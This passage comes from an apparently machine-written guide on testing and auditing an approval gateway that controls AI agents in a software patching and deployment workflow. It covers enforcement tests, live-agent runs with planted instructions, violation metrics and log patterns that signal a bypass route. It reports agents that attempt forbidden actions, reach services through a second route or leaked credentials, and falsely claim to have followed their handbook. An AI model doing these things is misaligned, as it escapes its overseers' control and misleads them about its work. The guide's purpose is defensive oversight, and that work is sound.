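| **Too early:** the deployment agent deploys while step 5 is still "started" | Tests not complete | Missing prerequisite: step 5, state "started" |
| **Twice:** the deployment agent repeats a finished deployment with a fresh token | No second deployment; the gateway returns the first result | Duplicate, with the first call's key |
| **Changed arguments:** the patcher installs 2.4.0 | Action doesn't match the approval | Approved hash and requested hash |
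| **Expired approval:** the patcher writes 61 minutes after Ben's approval | Approval expired | Approval identifier and expiry time |
| **Wrong agent:** the planner calls the patching tool for step 4 | Agent may not perform this step | Planner's name and the expected performer |
| **Withdrawn approval:** Ben withdraws after the patcher gets its token | No valid approval | Approval identifier and time of withdrawal |
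| **Direct call:** the patcher sends its token straight to the code host | Code host doesn't accept the token | Refusal in the code host's log, nothing in the gateway's |

The script should repeat these tests for every step they apply to. For the "too early" test, it should leave out one prerequisite at a time. Step 6 needs six such tests, one for each of the five earlier steps and one for the deployment gate. A gateway that wrongly checks only the most recent step would still refuse a call when the record is empty, so testing only with an empty record would miss the fault.

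Each test should start from a call that the gateway accepts and change only one thing. Otherwise a refusal might have an unrelated cause, such as a badly formed token, and the test would appear to pass. The script should also send two identical calls at the same time, because a gateway without proper locking may handle repeated calls correctly only when they arrive one after the other.

A tool that enforces its own rules can hide a fault in the gateway. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) distinguishes such tools from permissive ones, which check only that a call is well formed and that its target exists. In an example from *PolicyGuard* (2026), a verifying model wrongly approved a payment by gift card after the agent claimed the card's balance was sufficient. The airline's system refused the payment, so the database stayed correct and the run got full marks despite the verifier's failure.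 The team should put a fake tool that accepts every call behind the gateway and confirm that no forbidden call reaches it.

Tests also need to cover the parts of a call that a rule ignores. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested a rule on 22 prepared actions without an agent. The rule blocked all six prohibited actions and none of the 14 legitimate ones, but it let through both actions aimed at its known gaps. One sent sensitive text to a permitted address, and the rule checked the address but not the text. A rule for step 4 that checks the file path but not the content would have the same weakness.

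Users also change their instructions partway through a run. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes cancelling only the permissions that depend on the changed instruction. Suppose Ben has approved the same update for two repositories and Ana then changes the version she wants for one of them. The gateway should refuse the old update for that repository and still accept it for the other. The team needs to test both outcomes, because a system that cancels every approval after any change will send reviewers needless requests.

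### Testing with a live agent

A scripted test covers only the routes its author thought of. An agent with shell access might find a forgotten deployment key, so the team should also run real agents in the test copy. Some runs should include ordinary pressure, such as an absent approver and a deadline, and others should include planted instructions.

These runs are useful only if the agent gets as far as a privileged action. *PROBE* (2026) describes an auditing model that questioned airline agents to see whether they would break rules. The agents often searched for flights but rarely booked, changed or cancelled anything. In one conversation, the auditor kept asking for eight seats, but the agent never tried to book them, so the conversation didn't test the passenger limit. To avoid this, the team can start the run with steps 1 and 2 complete and step 3 still waiting, then ask the patcher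 to finish the job.

### What to measure

Four measures separate the agent's behaviour from the system's:

- **Violations attempted:** calls that break a rule, whether or not anything stopped them.
- **Violations executed:** attempted violations that took effect. The team should count these from the services' own records, because the gateway's log leaves out calls that bypassed it.
- **Legitimate runs blocked:** the share of runs in which the system refused a call that the rules allow.
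- **Tasks completed:** the share of runs that reached the right result with no violation executed.

The number of violations executed can be low simply because the agent rarely tries. Suppose two teams each test 1,000 runs:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | None | Gateway |
| Violations attempted | 2 | 300 |
| Violations executed | 2 | 3 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 100% | 1% |

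Team A has fewer executed violations, but nothing in its system blocks them. If it switches to a model that attempts 300 violations, all 300 will succeed, as will any attempted by an attacker who takes over the agent. Team B's agent attempts many more violations, but its gateway stops 99% of them. If an agent attempts no violations, the test gives no information about enforcement.

The last two measures show how much enforcement hinders legitimate work. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) compared five sets of rules in 225 runs with planted faults and misuse. From the loosest set to the strictest, the share of violations prevented rose from zero to 68%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 7%. Reporting only the first figure would make the strictest set look like a large improvement. In one *PolicyGuard* task, the verifier blocked legitimate work by requiring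 an agent to offer insurance again to a customer who had already declined it. The agent completed that task in two of four runs with the verifier and in all four without it.

### What zero failures in 300 trials can show

Suppose the script attempts 300 violations and the system stops them all. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

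(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

So a failure rate of about 1% is still compatible with the result. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials:

| Trials with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% failure rate may be tolerable when an agent makes occasional mistakes, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts against the same system would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

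The trials in this calculation are attempted violations, not runs. If a live agent attempts a violation in 2% of its runs, the team needs about 15,000 runs to collect 300 attempts, whereas a script can make that many in a few minutes.

The attempts must also be independent. A gateway that applies fixed rules returns the same result for the same call every time, so sending one forbidden call 300 times provides hardly more evidence than sending it once. For fixed rules, it is better to cover every combination of step, missing prerequisite and type of misuse than to aim for a particular number of trials. The formula is more useful where results can vary between attempts, for example because a model classifies commands or because a timing fault appears only when two calls arrive close together. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of attempt that the team sampled.

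### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor should not rely on agents' reports of their own work. Panavas and colleagues found that nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. The auditor should instead ask for:

- the workflow definition in use, its hash and the record of who approved it
- the results of the mutation tests, including the faults that the validator missed
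- the results of the enforcement tests, with logs from both the gateway and the services
- evidence that the tested version of the gateway and its rules is the one in production
- a list of every credential that can write to the repository or deploy, and who or what can read it
- all exceptions, such as steps excluded from a check and approvals given under emergency rules

The auditor should then choose about 20 recent deployments from the production service's own history, rather than the gateway's log, and trace each one back to its test results, approval and request. It also helps to pick two or three enforcement tests and watch the team run them.

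Many logs can't support this kind of tracing. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed recorded agent runs through a program that checks rules about the order of actions. The records rarely included approvals and never included times, so for rules that depend on earlier events, the program could only flag risky types of action. Shah and Kathrotia recommend linking each record to the previous one with a hash, so that an auditor can detect later changes and deletions. The hashes can't reveal an action that was never logged, so the auditor still has to start from the service's history.

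### Log patterns that suggest a second route or an unread gate

A change with no matching key in the gateway's log is the clearest sign of a second route. Other patterns are less conclusive and need a closer look:

| Pattern | Possible problem | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway refuses a change, and the same change appears in the repository minutes later | The agent found a second route | An engineer made the change by hand |
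| Patching runs finish as often as before, but with fewer calls through the gateway | Agents are using another tool | A new model needs fewer calls |
| Someone uses a deployment credential from an unfamiliar machine | The credential has leaked | The team moved the gateway |
| Approval takes a few seconds, however large the change | Nobody reads the request | The approver had already reviewed the change elsewhere |
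| One person approves many requests in a burst | The approver is clearing a queue | The requests were nearly identical |
| An approver never refuses anything | Nobody reads the request | All the requests were sound |

Response times can show the most time an approver could have spent on a review. If Cy approves 40 deployments in ten minutes, he spends an average of 15 seconds on each, which isn't enough to read the changes and the test results. A longer delay doesn't prove that he read them, because he might have been doing something else. The team can learn more by comparing his times for large and small changes and by checking whether he opened the linked test results.

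If an approver has never refused a real request, the team can check how they answered the fake requests it uses to test reviewers. An approver who has approved 200 real requests but rejected nine of ten fake ones is probably reading the requests.
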